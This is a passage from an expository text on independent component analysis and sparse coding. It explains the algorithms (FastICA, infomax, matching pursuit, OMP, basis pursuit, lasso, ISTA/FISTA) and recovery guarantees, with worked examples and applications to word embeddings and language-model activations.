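To find several components, FastICA uses several vectors and makes them perpendicular after every step to keep them from all converging on the same source. It can adjust the vectors one at a time or all together.

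The infomax method comes from neural networks. In *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1995), a network passes each weighted sum through an S-shaped function fᵢ and adjusts the weights to maximise the entropy of its outputs,

H(f₁(w₁ᵀx), …, f_d(w_dᵀx)).

Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the entropy is highest when the outputs are uniform and independent. If fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of source i, that happens when each wᵢ recovers its source. A change of variables shows that the entropy equals

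H(x) + log|det W| + Σᵢ E{log fᵢ′(wᵢᵀx)},

where W is the matrix with rows wᵢᵀ. The first term doesn't depend on the weights. If fᵢ′ is the density of source i, the other two terms are the average log-likelihood of the data under the ICA model, so infomax is maximum likelihood in another form. Bell and Sejnowski separated mixtures of up to ten speakers this way.

The assumed densities don't have to be exact. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that it's enough to guess correctly whether each source is more peaked or flatter than a Gaussian. If that guess is wrong, the method gives completely wrong results.

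### When ICA and sparse coding coincide

Bell and Sejnowski (1996) also trained the infomax network on natural scenes and published the work in full in 1997 as *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters*. Some of the filters looked like Gabor functions, resembling both the receptive fields of simple cells and the patterns Olshausen and Field had found. The ICA filters gave sparser outputs on natural scenes than filters from PCA or another kind of whitening.

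The agreement with Olshausen and Field has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose that the dictionary D is square and invertible and that there is no noise. Then each data point has exactly one code, α = D⁻¹x, so the inner loop of sparse coding has nothing left to search for. Learning means choosing W = D⁻¹ to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the infomax objective. With a Laplacian prior, this amounts to minimising

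√2 E{|α₁| + … + |α_d|} − log|det W|,

in which the first term is the L1 penalty. The second keeps the atoms from growing without limit, which Olshausen and Field had prevented by rescaling them.

When the data are white, W is a rotation, so the determinant term is constant and only the L1 norm matters. For the two Laplace sources, this norm averages 1.41 at the true angle and 1.50 at 45 degrees, so minimizing it recovers the sources. For two uniform sources of the same variance, it averages 1.73 at the true angle and 1.63 at 45 degrees, so minimizing it would select the 45-degree mixtures instead. ICA with an appropriate measure still finds the uniform sources. Sparse coding and ICA therefore coincide only when the dictionary is complete, the noise is negligible and the coefficients are sparse.

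Researchers disagree about how much independence ICA gains on photographs. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, report that some earlier studies found the dependence beyond pairwise correlations to be insignificant, while others credited ICA with an extra gain of more than 100 percent over methods that only remove correlations. ICA reliably produces oriented filters, but these don't show that the coefficients are close to independent.

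### More sources than recordings

Standard ICA finds at most d components, because W has d rows. On data built from the three two-dimensional atoms in the first section, it could return only two directions. Lewicki and Sejnowski extended ICA to overcomplete dictionaries by reintroducing the search for a code.

They assumed Gaussian noise and a Laplacian prior, as in the previous section. In the limit of no noise, the most probable code is the one with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x exactly, and linear programming finds it. This code needs at most d nonzero coefficients. In effect, each data point picks out its own complete dictionary from the larger set, and Lewicki and Sejnowski used this fact to carry the mathematics of square matrices over to the overcomplete case. After several approximations, their learning rule becomes

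ΔA ∝ −A(zsᵀ + I),

where z is the slope of the log prior at the best code. For a square A this is essentially the rule of standard ICA.

The algorithm was tested on artificial data with three sources mixed into two channels, and again with four sources. In every run, the learned directions matched the true ones, usually within 20 iterations. The lengths of the atoms were less accurate. Knowing the mixing matrix A isn't enough to recover the sources exactly, because mixing three sources into two channels loses information, so the code is only the most probable estimate of the sources.

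A dictionary of 128 atoms, learned from 64-sample segments of one person reading ten sentences, needed about 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. This is good evidence for learning the atoms from data, but it doesn't show that extra atoms helped, since both dictionaries were equally overcomplete.

### Word embeddings

Word embeddings suit ICA because their distribution is far from Gaussian even after whitening. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied FastICA to 300-dimensional embeddings. Many of the resulting axes had a recognisable theme. The word "ferrari", for example, had large coefficients on an axis for cars and another for Italian things.

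To measure this, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five highest-scoring words on each axis, added an unrelated word, and computed how clearly it stood apart from the other five. ICA scored 1.57, ahead of 1.26 for varimax (an older method of rotating axes) and 1.13 for PCA. When they set all but the few largest coefficients of each word to zero, ICA embeddings also kept the most information, as measured by tests of analogy and word similarity.

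More broadly, they claim that the axes are nearly universal. They ran ICA separately on embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, then matched the axes using translated words. The matched axes correlated strongly, and themes such as first names, ships and the sea, plants and meals appeared in every language. They found similar matches between static word embeddings and the contextual vectors of BERT, an early transformer, and between several image-recognition models.

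A translation test measures the agreement. The table gives the percentage of English words whose nearest neighbour in the other language was a correct translation, averaged over five languages. The distorted version applies a different random rotation and scaling to each language.

| Method | Fitted on both languages together | Original embeddings | Distorted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear map | Yes | 84.72 | 55.28 |
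| Best rotation | Yes | 84.95 | 18.72 |
| ICA | No | 19.48 | 18.60 |
| PCA | No | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On the original embeddings, ICA is far behind the supervised methods. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as comparable to them, but this is true only against the best rotation on distorted data, where ICA has an advantage because whitening undoes the distortion. Still, nearly 20 percent is much too high for chance among 50,000 words, so the languages must share a good part of their structure, though "universal" is too strong a word for it.

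FastICA starts from random vectors, so a second run may give different components. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran it ten times each on English, Japanese and Chinese embeddings of the same kind and grouped the components from all ten runs into 300 clusters per language. They scored each cluster by how much more similar its members were to one another than to components outside it. Scores dropped sharply below 0.8, and only 118 English, 104 Chinese and 64 Japanese clusters exceeded that level, so well over half of the components in each language were not reliably reproducible.

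This doesn't contradict Comon's theorem, which assumes that the data follow the model exactly and that we know their distribution. Real embeddings are a limited sample and may not be sums of independent sources. Components that are close to Gaussian are also hard to identify from a limited sample.

Li and colleagues then compared 118 components from each language, using a statistical test to decide which ones matched. They found 47 groups that spanned at least two languages, 26 of which included all three. The groups contained 120 of the 354 components, or about a third. Taking 118 from every language meant including at least 54 Japanese components below the 0.8 level, which may have lowered the number of matches.

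Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.364, which Li and colleagues interpreted as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement. But kappa measures how much the judges agreed with one another, so it can't show on its own that they found the axes similar.

### Language-model activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the small language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They argue that earlier work, including a 2023 comparison with sparse autoencoders, underrated ICA because it relied on standard software that handles activations poorly. A few tokens have enormous activations, and a few components that fail to converge can make the algorithm reject a whole layer.

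For each layer, they collected one million activations and divided each by its length so that the largest ones no longer dominated. They accepted a fit once 95 percent of the components had stabilised. With these changes, FastICA succeeded on 10 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, up from 2. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components until the fit worked.

They then measured the kurtosis of the activations along different directions. Activations along random directions were close to Gaussian, as expected for mixtures of many sources. ICA directions had the highest kurtosis, which is consistent with the method's search for non-Gaussian directions. The atoms of publicly available sparse autoencoders also had much higher kurtosis than random directions, although the autoencoders had not been trained to increase it.

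To test whether the components meant anything, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of three models, excluding any that had not stabilised. Annotators could describe 142 of the 150 and were highly confident about 127. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for those 127 and judged 121 of the labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. One component in GPT-2 Small, labelled as gaming language, scored 21.5 on a sentence advising when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

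The figures are impressive, but many of the components are simple. The most common type, with 54 components, responds mainly to particular words, such as "after". The annotators didn't label sparse-autoencoder features or random directions by the same procedure, so we can't tell from the audit which method gives more readable directions.

Liu and Han compared ICA directly with sparse autoencoders on two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for these autoencoders. One of them, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from only a few features. ICA was competitive with the public sparse autoencoders and better than PCA on all three models. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat sparse autoencoders restricted to smaller dictionaries, so its success there isn't just a result of having fewer features to choose from.

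The other test removes the features most associated with one class and checks whether this degrades a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of features. When it removed more, the sparse autoencoders did about as well as ICA and sometimes better. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

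ICA and sparse autoencoders find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the closest atom in a sparse autoencoder for the same layer, using absolute cosine similarity (1 for directions on the same line, 0 for perpendicular ones). The median similarity among the audited components was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model. The best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75, and the worst were around 0.1. When the match was poor, the closest atom was usually inactive on the text that most strongly activated the ICA component.

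In one sentence about a visit to a bank, the sparse autoencoder's features mostly peaked on single tokens, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This single example is consistent with how the two methods work. A sparse autoencoder sets most coefficients to exactly zero, whereas ICA gives every component some score on every token.

ICA's main advantage is that it needs far less data than a sparse autoencoder. Liu and Han used a million activations per layer, while Google trained each sparse autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The main limitation is the number of components. ICA can find at most 2,304 per layer in Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 16,000 features in the sparse autoencoder they tested there, and it finds fewer on layers where FastICA converged only after the number of components was halved.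 With fewer components than dimensions, ICA also can't reconstruct an activation exactly, which makes it less suitable for editing a model's behavior. Liu and Han recommend it as a quick first look at a layer before deciding whether to train a larger dictionary.

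## Finding the sparse code when the dictionary is known

### Why exact search is hard

With a square dictionary, ICA needs no search for a code, because inverting the matrix gives the only one. An overcomplete dictionary brings the search back. If we allow at most k atoms, the best code is the α that minimises

‖x − Dα‖² subject to ‖α‖₀ ≤ k.

Once the support is chosen, finding the coefficients is an ordinary least squares problem, which is easy. Choosing the support is the hard part. If the atoms are perpendicular, the best support is the k atoms whose inner products with x are largest in absolute value. When atoms overlap, how much one atom helps depends on which others are in the code, and there are far too many supports to try them all.

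Natarajan proved in 1995 that the problem is NP-hard, and Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, report the same result. The proof starts from a puzzle with no known efficient solution, which is to decide, given 3k objects and a list of triples, whether some k of the triples cover every object exactly once. The proof turns this into sparse coding by making each triple an atom with equal entries in its three positions and zeros elsewhere, and letting x have a 1 in all 3k positions. Any k atoms have at most 3k nonzero positions between them, so they can reproduce x only if no two of them overlap. A fast method for finding the best k-atom code would therefore solve the puzzle. So would a fast method that guaranteed an error within a hundred times the minimum, because the minimum is zero whenever an exact cover exists, and the method's error would then have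 to be zero too.

This hardness result concerns the worst dictionaries, and small problems can still be solved. In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch (2007) solved small instances exactly with branch-and-cut, which rules out whole groups of supports at once, and used the solutions to evaluate faster methods. These methods either build the support one atom at a time or replace the L0 count with the L1 norm.

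### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang published matching pursuit in 1993. For atoms of length one, it works as follows.

1. Set every coefficient to zero and the residual r to x.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom dⱼ whose inner product c = ⟨r, dⱼ⟩ is largest in absolute value.
3. Add c to the coefficient αⱼ.
4. Subtract c dⱼ from r.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the code has k atoms or the residual is small enough.

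Each round lowers the squared error by exactly c², so the algorithm always takes the largest immediate gain. Such algorithms are called greedy.

In the three-atom example from the first section, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the point x = (1.2, 1.6) has inner products of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 with the atoms. Matching pursuit picks d₃ with coefficient 2. The residual is then zero, and the algorithm stops with the sparsest code.

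For the point (1, 1), the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the algorithm again picks d₃ first, this time leaving a residual of (0.16, −0.12). In the next two rounds it picks d₁ with coefficient 0.16 and then d₂ with coefficient −0.12. The final code, (0.16, −0.12, 1.4), uses three atoms, although d₁ and d₂ alone would be enough.

If d₂ were missing from the dictionary, the algorithm would never finish. It would alternate between d₃ and d₁, because subtracting one atom's share reintroduces some error along the other. Each step would multiply the residual's length by 0.6, the inner product of the two atoms.

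### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, removed this defect by recomputing all the coefficients after every choice.

1. Set the residual r to x and start with an empty list of atoms.
2. Add to the list the atom whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value.
3. Fit x by least squares using only the atoms on the list, which gives each of them a new coefficient.
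4. Set r to what remains, x − Dα.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the list has k atoms or the residual is small enough.

After the fit, the residual is perpendicular to every atom on the list, so the algorithm never picks the same atom twice. With m atoms it reaches the smallest possible error in at most m rounds. For the point (1, 1), it picks d₃ and then d₁ as before, but the fit changes their coefficients to 1.25 and 0.25, and the error is zero after two rounds.

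But each round of orthogonal matching pursuit takes more computation than one of plain matching pursuit. Pati and colleagues compared the two algorithms using a dictionary of 351 wavelets, which are short wave-like pulses. On one signal, orthogonal matching pursuit needed far fewer rounds but 3 to 8 times as much computation to reach a given error. On another signal, a combination of exactly three atoms, it finished in three rounds, and plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. They conjectured that the orthogonal version would need less computation when the dictionary is very redundant, but two signals are too few to confirm this.

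### When the first choice is wrong

Least squares corrects the coefficients but never removes an atom from the list. If d₁ and d₂ generated the point (1, 1), both algorithms wrongly choose d₃ in the first round, because it resembles the sum of d₁ and d₂ more than either one does. Orthogonal matching pursuit then reaches zero error with d₃ and d₁, so the fit doesn't reveal the mistake.

Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, show how bad this can get. They describe a dictionary of 1,024 atoms in which the signal s is an equal mixture of the first ten, which are perpendicular to one another. Each of the other 1,014 atoms is a decoy that contains some of s plus a direction of its own:

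dᵢ = √0.2 s + √0.8 eᵢ.

If s has length one, its inner product is 0.45 with each decoy and 0.32 with each of the ten true atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore picks a decoy first, and the same comparison favours a decoy in every later round until all 1,014 have been chosen. After ten rounds, 29 percent of the signal's squared length is still missing, whereas the ten true atoms would have reproduced it exactly. This happens even though the dictionary isn't overcomplete. Its atoms are linearly independent, so s has only one exact code, and inverting the matrix would find it.

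A milder version of that artificial example arises naturally when atoms form a finely spaced series. Chen and colleagues added two cosines with nearly equal frequencies and analysed the sum using a dictionary with four times as many cosines as the signal had dimensions. Matching pursuit first chose a frequency between the two true ones and then made many alternating corrections. The resulting code made the sum of two tones look like a complicated signal.

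### Basis pursuit and the lasso

Basis pursuit, which Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative, weighs all the atoms together. Among the codes that reproduce x exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest L1 norm:

minimise ‖α‖₁ subject to Dα = x.

Basis pursuit found both frequencies in the signal made of two close cosines. In another synthetic signal made of six atoms, it identified all six, while matching pursuit made mistakes on four that lay close together. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients spread the signal over every atom that overlapped with any of the six.

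Minimising the L1 norm tends to make some coefficients exactly zero, while minimising the sum of squares does not, and the reason is geometric. Each code is a point in a space with one axis per atom. With three atoms, the codes whose L1 norm is at most some size form an octahedron with its six corners on the axes. The codes that reproduce x form a straight line, and the code with the smallest L1 norm is where an inflating octahedron first touches that line. This is usually at a corner, where two of the three coefficients are exactly zero, or on an edge, where one is. For x = (1.2, 1.6) the contact is at the corner (0, 0, 2). The codes with a limited sum of squares form a ball, which has no corners, and it first touches the same line at (0.6, 0.8, 1), where no coefficient is zero.

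Chen and colleagues compute the answer by writing each coefficient as a difference of two non-negative numbers, α = u − v, and minimising the sum of all the entries of u and v. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The simplex method, a classic way to solve these, starts with a full set of d atoms and repeatedly swaps one for a better one, so it can undo an early choice, which orthogonal matching pursuit can't do.

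Noisy data call for the compromise from the first section,

F(α) = ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁.

Chen and colleagues call this basis pursuit denoising, and statisticians call it the lasso, after a 1996 paper by Robert Tibshirani. At the minimum, every atom in the code satisfies

⟨dⱼ, x − Dα⟩ = λ sign(αⱼ),

and every atom outside it has an inner product with the residual of at most λ in absolute value. An atom therefore has to explain enough of the residual to pay for its coefficient, and if λ exceeds every inner product with x, the code is empty.

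The main obstacle was the size of the linear program. It had 212,992 unknowns for a signal of 8,192 samples and a wavelet packet dictionary with 13 times as many atoms as samples. Chen and colleagues could solve problems this large because of advances in interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the set of allowed solutions instead of swapping atoms one at a time. They also used only dictionaries with fast formulas, like the fast Fourier transform, that replace multiplication by the full matrix. A dictionary learned from data generally has no such formula, so large problems need an algorithm with very simple steps.

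### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) deals with the two terms of F in turn. The squared error has the gradient −Dᵀ(x − Dα), so a step of size η downhill takes the code to

z = α + η Dᵀ(x − Dα).

This ignores the penalty. To include it, ISTA replaces the squared error near the current code with a simple bowl-shaped approximation and minimises

(1/2η)‖a − z‖² + λ‖a‖₁

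over a. No coefficient in this expression affects any other, so the problem splits into m copies of the one-dimensional problem in the first section. The solution moves each entry of z toward zero by ηλ and stops at zero if it gets there, an operation called soft thresholding:

soft(z, t) = sign(z) max(|z| − t, 0).

The whole algorithm is therefore one line,

α ← soft(α + η Dᵀ(x − Dα), ηλ),

repeated until the code settles. Setting η = 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, guarantees that F never increases.

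For the three atoms L is 2, so η is 0.5. With x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.5, starting from zero, ISTA goes through these codes:

| Step | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

All three atoms enter the code at once because all three resemble x. The coefficient on d₃ then grows by 0.05 per step while the other two shrink, until soft thresholding sets them to exactly zero. Unlike greedy methods, which add atoms to an empty code, ISTA here starts with too many atoms and removes the extra ones.

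The slow slide is typical. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that after n steps, ISTA's cost exceeds the minimum by at most

L‖α⁰ − α*‖² / 2n,

where α⁰ is the starting code and α* the best one. Their faster version, FISTA, applies the same update at a point slightly ahead of the current code, in the direction of the last move:

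y = αⁿ + ((tₙ − 1)/tₙ₊₁)(αⁿ − αⁿ⁻¹), with t₁ = 1 and tₙ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₙ²))/2.

The fraction in front starts at zero and approaches one, so the algorithm gathers momentum as it goes. The extra arithmetic is trivial, and the bound falls to

2L‖α⁰ − α*‖² / (n + 1)².

In the example, the bounds guarantee an objective value within 0.001 of the minimum after 2,250 steps of ISTA or 94 of FISTA. ISTA actually reaches that accuracy in 17 steps, so the bounds are a poor guide to the running time on an easy problem.

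FISTA converges faster than ISTA on hard problems. Beck and Teboulle blurred a 256 × 256 pixel photograph, added a little noise and used both algorithms to recover a sparse wavelet code for the original. After 1,000 steps, ISTA's objective was 0.245, still above the 0.240 that FISTA reached in 100. In a smaller test with a known optimum, FISTA needed 275 steps to match ISTA's result after 10,000. But λ was zero in that test, so it measures the benefit of momentum for plain least squares, without a sparsity penalty.

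### The locally competitive algorithm

Christopher Rozell and colleagues showed in 2008 that a network of simple neuron-like units can solve the same problem. In their locally competitive algorithm, unit i has an internal state uᵢ and an output αᵢ, which follow

τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼαⱼ, with αᵢ = soft(uᵢ, λ).

As in Olshausen and Field's network, bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the input, and Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of atoms i and j. The constant τ sets how fast the units' states change. The input drives each unit in proportion to how well its atom matches, but a unit has no output until its state passes λ. It then inhibits every unit whose atom overlaps with its own, or excites it if the inner product is negative. In Olshausen and Field's main experiment, by contrast, most coefficients stayed small but nonzero, and even these small coefficients inhibited or excited other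 units.

With x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.5, the third unit settles at a state of 2 and an output of 1.5. It inhibits the first unit by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, leaving a state of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. It inhibits the second by 1.2, leaving a state of 0.4. Both states are below λ, so these units output 0, and the overall output is the lasso code.

The network is closely related to ISTA. Each uᵢ drifts toward bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼαⱼ, which is exactly the z that ISTA computes with a step size of 1. A step that large can overshoot when many atoms overlap, and the network avoids this by changing each uᵢ gradually.

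Rozell and colleagues also allowed other thresholds. A hard threshold outputs uᵢ unchanged when it exceeds λ and zero otherwise. The third unit then settles at 2, which reduces the states of the other two to zero. This version minimises a cost that counts active units instead of adding up their outputs. Such a cost can have several local minima, so the network may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

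### Shrinkage and refitting

Matching pursuit returned a coefficient of 2 for d₃, and the lasso returned 1.5. This is the shrinkage mentioned in the first section, and the condition for the lasso's minimum explains why the missing 0.5 equals λ. It requires the residual to have an inner product of exactly λ with every atom in the code, so some of each atom's contribution has to stay in the residual. If S is the support and σ lists the signs of its coefficients, the lasso code is

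α_S = (least-squares coefficients on S) − λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹σ,

where D_S holds the atoms in S. When those atoms are perpendicular, every coefficient loses λ. When they overlap, the loss depends on the inner products. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.6 and positive coefficients lose λ/1.6 each.

The L1 penalty causes a systematic error. When the atoms are perpendicular, it always moves coefficients toward zero, whereas noise raises some and lowers others, so its effect averages out over many data points. Small coefficients lose the largest fraction of their value. With λ = 0.5, a coefficient of 2 loses a quarter of its value, a coefficient of 0.6 loses five sixths, and a coefficient of 0.4 becomes zero. Lowering λ reduces the loss but also gives nonzero coefficients to atoms that fit only noise.

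The usual remedy is to keep the lasso's support and discard its coefficients. A least-squares fit on the chosen atoms, the same calculation as in orthogonal matching pursuit, restores the 2. But refitting can't restore an atom that the penalty has removed, as the point (1, 1) shows:

| Method | Code for (1.2, 1.6) | Code for (1, 1) | Length of residual for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, k = 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (0.16, 0, 1.4) | 0.12 |
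| Orthogonal matching pursuit, k = 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | (0, 0, 1.9) | (0.19, 0, 1.19) | 0.11 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.54 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5, then refitting | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1.4) | 0.20 |

### Choosing a method

Greedy methods control k directly, because they stop after choosing k atoms. The lasso controls it only through λ, and the same λ can give different numbers of atoms for different points. For (1, 1), the lasso uses two atoms when λ is below 0.4, one from 0.4 to 1.4, and none above that. For (1.2, 1.6), it uses one atom for λ up to 2. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses FISTA to solve a lasso problem for each activation of a language model, and describes a hard limit on k as an equivalent formulation. The equivalence is loose, because the two formulations can give different atoms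 and different coefficients, as the table shows.

Matching pursuit is also cheap. Valentin and colleagues use it on language-model activations and report that a code usually takes less than a millisecond, even with a large dictionary. Their implementation computes the inner products between all pairs of atoms once, for the whole dataset. When the algorithm then subtracts c dⱼ from the residual, the new inner products follow from the old ones,

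Dᵀr ← Dᵀr − c Dᵀdⱼ,

and Dᵀdⱼ is already in memory. For 16,000 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the initial product Dᵀx takes about 37 million multiplications, and each round after that takes only about 16,000. A plain ISTA step repeats a product of the larger size every time, so a hundred steps cost roughly a hundred times as much as the whole of matching pursuit.

The lasso takes more computation than a greedy method, but it can drop an atom that looked good at the start. Its objective has no suboptimal local minima, so ISTA, FISTA and the locally competitive algorithm all approach the same minimum. These advantages matter most when atoms overlap heavily. When atoms are nearly perpendicular and few are active, a greedy method rarely makes a wrong first choice. It also avoids the lasso's shrinkage of coefficients toward zero. Theorems guarantee that both approaches find the right atoms when the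 overlap and the number of active atoms are small enough.

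## When a sparse code is unique and recoverable

### Atoms that cancel out

In the three-atom example, the point (1, 1) has three equally sparse codes, while (1.2, 1.6) has a single sparsest one. What separates the two cases is how few atoms can cancel one another out. No two of these atoms cancel, but all three do:

0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂ − d₃ = 0.

David Donoho and Michael Elad named this quantity the spark in 2003. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning a set whose weighted sum can be zero without all the weights being zero. Here the spark is 3.

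If the spark is greater than 2k, no point has two codes with k or fewer atoms. Suppose two different codes α and β, each with at most k atoms, reproduced the same point. Then D(α − β) = 0, so the atoms used by α − β would be linearly dependent. But α − β has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so the spark would be at most 2k. The condition is also necessary. If a weighted sum of 2k or fewer atoms is zero, with all weights nonzero, moving half of the terms to the other side gives two codes for one point, each with at most k atoms.

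In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors are dependent. A dictionary with independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*. When the spark is d + 1, codes with up to d/2 atoms are unique. But computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through subsets of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparse code itself.

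Knowing the signs of the coefficients can also help. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue by three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so a dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, ⅔, ⅔) are represented by the same point. The spark is 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for single colours. But amounts of colour can't be negative, so every mixture of two colours is unique as well. Requiring nonnegative coefficients doesn't make the code for (1, 1) in the earlier example unique, because d₁ + d₂ and 0.25 d₁ + 1.25 d₃ both have positive coefficients.

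### Coherence

A cheaper test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. Computing it takes one pass over all pairs, and it limits the spark from below:

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

For the proof, take p atoms that cancel out, and let c₁ be the largest of their weights in absolute value. The inner product of the whole sum with d₁ is zero, so c₁ must balance the contributions of the other p − 1 atoms. Each of these is at most μ|c₁|. Hence 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Codes are therefore unique whenever

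k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Under this same condition, orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation both find the code. For orthogonal matching pursuit, let c be the coefficient of largest magnitude in the true code. The inner product of x with the corresponding atom has magnitude at least |c|(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 atoms can reduce it by at most μ|c|. For an atom outside the support, the magnitude is at most |c|kμ. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the algorithm picks a correct atom. The residual is still a combination of the true atoms, so the same argument applies in every later round.

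For L1 minimisation, any rival code differs from the true one by a vector e with De = 0. By an argument like the one for the spark, no entry of e accounts for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the L1 norm of e. The k entries on the true support therefore make up less than half of that norm. Moving from the true code to the rival can lower the code's L1 norm by at most the contribution of those k entries, while the entries outside the support raise it by more, so the rival has the larger L1 norm.

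The three-atom dictionary has inner products of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8 and the limit is 1.125. The guarantee therefore covers only one-atom codes. That is the right answer for this dictionary, but coherence depends on a single pair of atoms and often sets the limit too low.

Tropp's *Greed is Good* gave a finer condition that covers both methods and applies to one support at a time. Suppose we fit each atom outside the support by least squares, using only the atoms inside. If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1 for every outside atom, both methods recover any code on that support. For the support {d₁, d₂}, the outside atom d₃ has coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, and both methods go wrong on d₁ + d₂. In the previous section's dictionary with 1,014 decoys, each decoy's coefficients on the ten true atoms add up to 1.41.

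Noise tightens the requirement. Let r be the length of the noise vector divided by the smallest nonzero coefficient. Bruckstein and colleagues give a theorem in which orthogonal matching pursuit finds the correct support if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − r/μ.

When r reaches one half, the limit is ½ whatever the coherence, and the theorem covers no codes at all.

### The Welch bound

An overcomplete dictionary can't have zero coherence, and the Welch bound says how low it can go:

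μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

The bound comes from DᵀD, the matrix of all m² inner products between atoms. It has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal, so the squares of its entries add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m to this sum, and the other m(m − 1) entries must make up the rest. The largest of them is as small as possible when they all have the same absolute value, which gives the bound.

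A dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if every pair of atoms has the same absolute inner product and the atoms cover all directions evenly. Such an arrangement is called an equiangular tight frame. The three colour vectors are an example, since their pairwise inner products are all −0.5.

For activations from Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304) and a dictionary of m = 16,384 atoms, the Welch bound is 0.0193, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 26 active atoms. Enlarging the dictionary lowers this limit only slightly, to 24, as the Welch bound approaches 1/√d = 1/48. Valentin and colleagues point out that the number of active atoms coherence can guarantee grows only in proportion to √d. Covering 300 atoms, roughly the average number active per token in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, would require about 360,000 dimensions.

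Those figures assume the best dictionary that the Welch bound allows. If we draw 16,384 atoms at random in 2,304 dimensions, the most similar pair typically has an inner product of about 0.12, and the guarantee covers only codes that use at most 4 atoms.

### Worst cases and typical cases

In practice, algorithms recover codes with many more atoms than the coherence guarantee covers. Bruckstein and colleagues drew 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one-atom codes. They tested 100 random codes for each number of atoms k, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation recovered the codes up to k = 26. Orthogonal matching pursuit did slightly better, but they note that this advantage disappears when the coefficients are random signs instead of Gaussian.

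The coherence proof is pessimistic because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all of them hinder recovery. If 100 atoms of the random dictionary with d = 2,304 are active with coefficients of +1 or −1, the coherence bound allows an inactive atom to have an inner product of up to 100 × 0.12 = 12 with the data point. The actual inner product is usually around 0.2, because a typical overlap is about 0.02 and the signs vary, so most of the contributions cancel.

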